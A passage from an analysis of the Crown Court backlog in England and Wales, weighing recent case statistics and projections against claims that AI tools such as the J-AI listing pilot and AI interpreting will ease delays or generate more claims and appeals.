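| December 2025 | 80,203 |
| March 2026 | 80,061 |
| June 2026 | 80,829 |

The backlog figure for June 2026, which the Ministry of Justice published in September, was a record. The ministry says almost a third of the cases had been open for a year or longer. Figures for July to September are due on 10 December.

The backlog fell by 37 cases in the spring, from a revised December total of 80,098. The Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026) called this the first quarterly fall since 2023 and said it cast doubt on the case for restricting juries. Sackman replied that investment and efficiency were starting to stabilise the backlog but couldn't reverse it alone, according to Solicitors Journal's *Court backlog figures show ongoing challenges*. Both drew broad conclusions from a small change. By September, statisticians had revised the December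 total again, to 80,462, an increase about ten times as large as the fall.

The slowdown over a longer period is more convincing. The backlog grew by about 2,500 cases (3%) in the year to June 2026, compared with 8% during 2025. Even the ministry's low-demand projection, which reaches 107,000 by March 2030, requires growth of about 7,000 a year from now. In Canadian Lawyer's *UK Crown court backlog passes 80,000 cases in new high*, Andrew Thomas of the Criminal Bar Association pointed out in the spring that growth was slowing before the cap was lifted. If the slowdown continues, Lammy's figure of 200,000 will be much too high. But one year is too short to be confident, and HMCTS (2026) said in May that new cases were becoming more complex.

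So far, the backlog's growth seems to have slowed more because fewer cases are arriving than because the courts are working faster. Between April and June 2026 the Crown Court received 28,234 cases and completed 27,837, according to the Ministry of Justice. Allowing for bank holidays, it received about 3% fewer cases per working day than in 2025 and completed about 1% more. The ineffective rate, which is the share of trials postponed on the day, was still 25%, the same as in 2024 and 2025.

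These statistics can't show whether AI has helped. Ministers named only two pilot courts for J-AI. If those were of average size and the tool had raised their completions by 10%, the national total would have risen by about 70 cases a quarter, much less than the statisticians' revision to the December figure. The uncapped days and the London blitz, which began in April, could easily hide a change that small. The December release won't show any effect of the new listing rules either, because it covers only the months before they began.

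In October 2026, the Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* concluded that the previous prime minister's government had made "fragile progress" on criminal justice, and that sustaining it would take further action and difficult political choices.

### Does Leveson expect too much of AI?

Shaun Yates, an academic who studies the lower criminal courts, thinks Leveson's optimism about AI is unjustified. In *Reviewing The Leveson Review Part II* (2026), published a week after the efficiency review, he called its vision of AI "borderline utopian" and its safeguards "somewhat performative". His main example is interpreting. Leveson wrote that AI translation might surpass human interpreters in the near future, although his own sources put its accuracy at 80% for Spanish, 57% for Vietnamese and as little as 6% for some other languages. Yates also asks why courts that can't keep their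 microphones working should expect to succeed with far more complex technology.

The criticism is strongest for AI tools that rely on audio. A listing tool such as J-AI doesn't rely on audio, though it does depend on courts keeping accurate records. Leveson recommended trying AI interpreting only in preliminary hearings. Translation software is improving quickly, so older scores may understate what it can do now. But Yates is right that Leveson recommended wide adoption before anyone had shown that these tools save time in English criminal courts.

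If Yates is right and the tools fail, the official projections would hardly change, because they don't include any savings from AI. But the ministry would lose its hope of getting the backlog well below 87,000. That hope matters more now that Norris has dropped the Bench Division, because the remaining reforms leave the court with little spare capacity.

Yates also argues that Leveson's loose use of the word "efficiency" hides conflicts between speed and fairness. A court could complete more cases by giving each one less time, which would improve the backlog figures even if it made the process less fair. HMCTS should therefore check appeals and complaints as well as completions when it evaluates J-AI.

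### Could AI bring the courts more cases?

AI also makes it easier to start a legal claim. The best evidence comes from judicial review, in which people ask a court to rule that a public body acted unlawfully. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the full-year total would be 5,260, 44% more than in 2025. (The paper gives the increase as 36%, apparently because it divides by the average of the two years.) Mr Justice Chamberlain, the judge in charge of the court that hears these claims, suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to write them.

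That suspicion is reasonable but unproven. Judicial review caseloads have risen and fallen before, and claims about subjects such as housing and planning regularly exceeded 2,000 a year in the 1990s and 2000s, long before chatbots. If judges now refuse a larger share of claims at the first stage, that would suggest that more of them are weak. More claims aren't necessarily bad, since some people may be using AI to bring a good case that they couldn't have afforded before.

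AI is less likely to add cases to the Crown Court than to courts where people can start a case by filling in a form, because the number of Crown Court cases depends mainly on the police and prosecutors. But AI could still increase that number. Leveson wants it to help investigators and prosecutors get through digital evidence faster, which might lead them to charge more people or charge them sooner. That would benefit victims, but the backlog would grow unless the court sped up too.

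AI could also increase the number of appeals from the magistrates' courts. A chatbot can draft an application for permission to appeal in minutes, and more defendants will have a reason to apply once magistrates hear more serious cases. The ministry expects the new appeals process to save only 500 sitting days a year, and a large increase in applications could use up much of that saving.

During a trial, lawyers could use AI to produce more applications and longer written arguments that judges would have to read. Baroness Carr has found that AI-assisted submissions can be more helpful, which suggests that the extra material won't always waste time. HMCTS could measure the effect by recording how many applications lawyers make in each case and how long judges spend on them.
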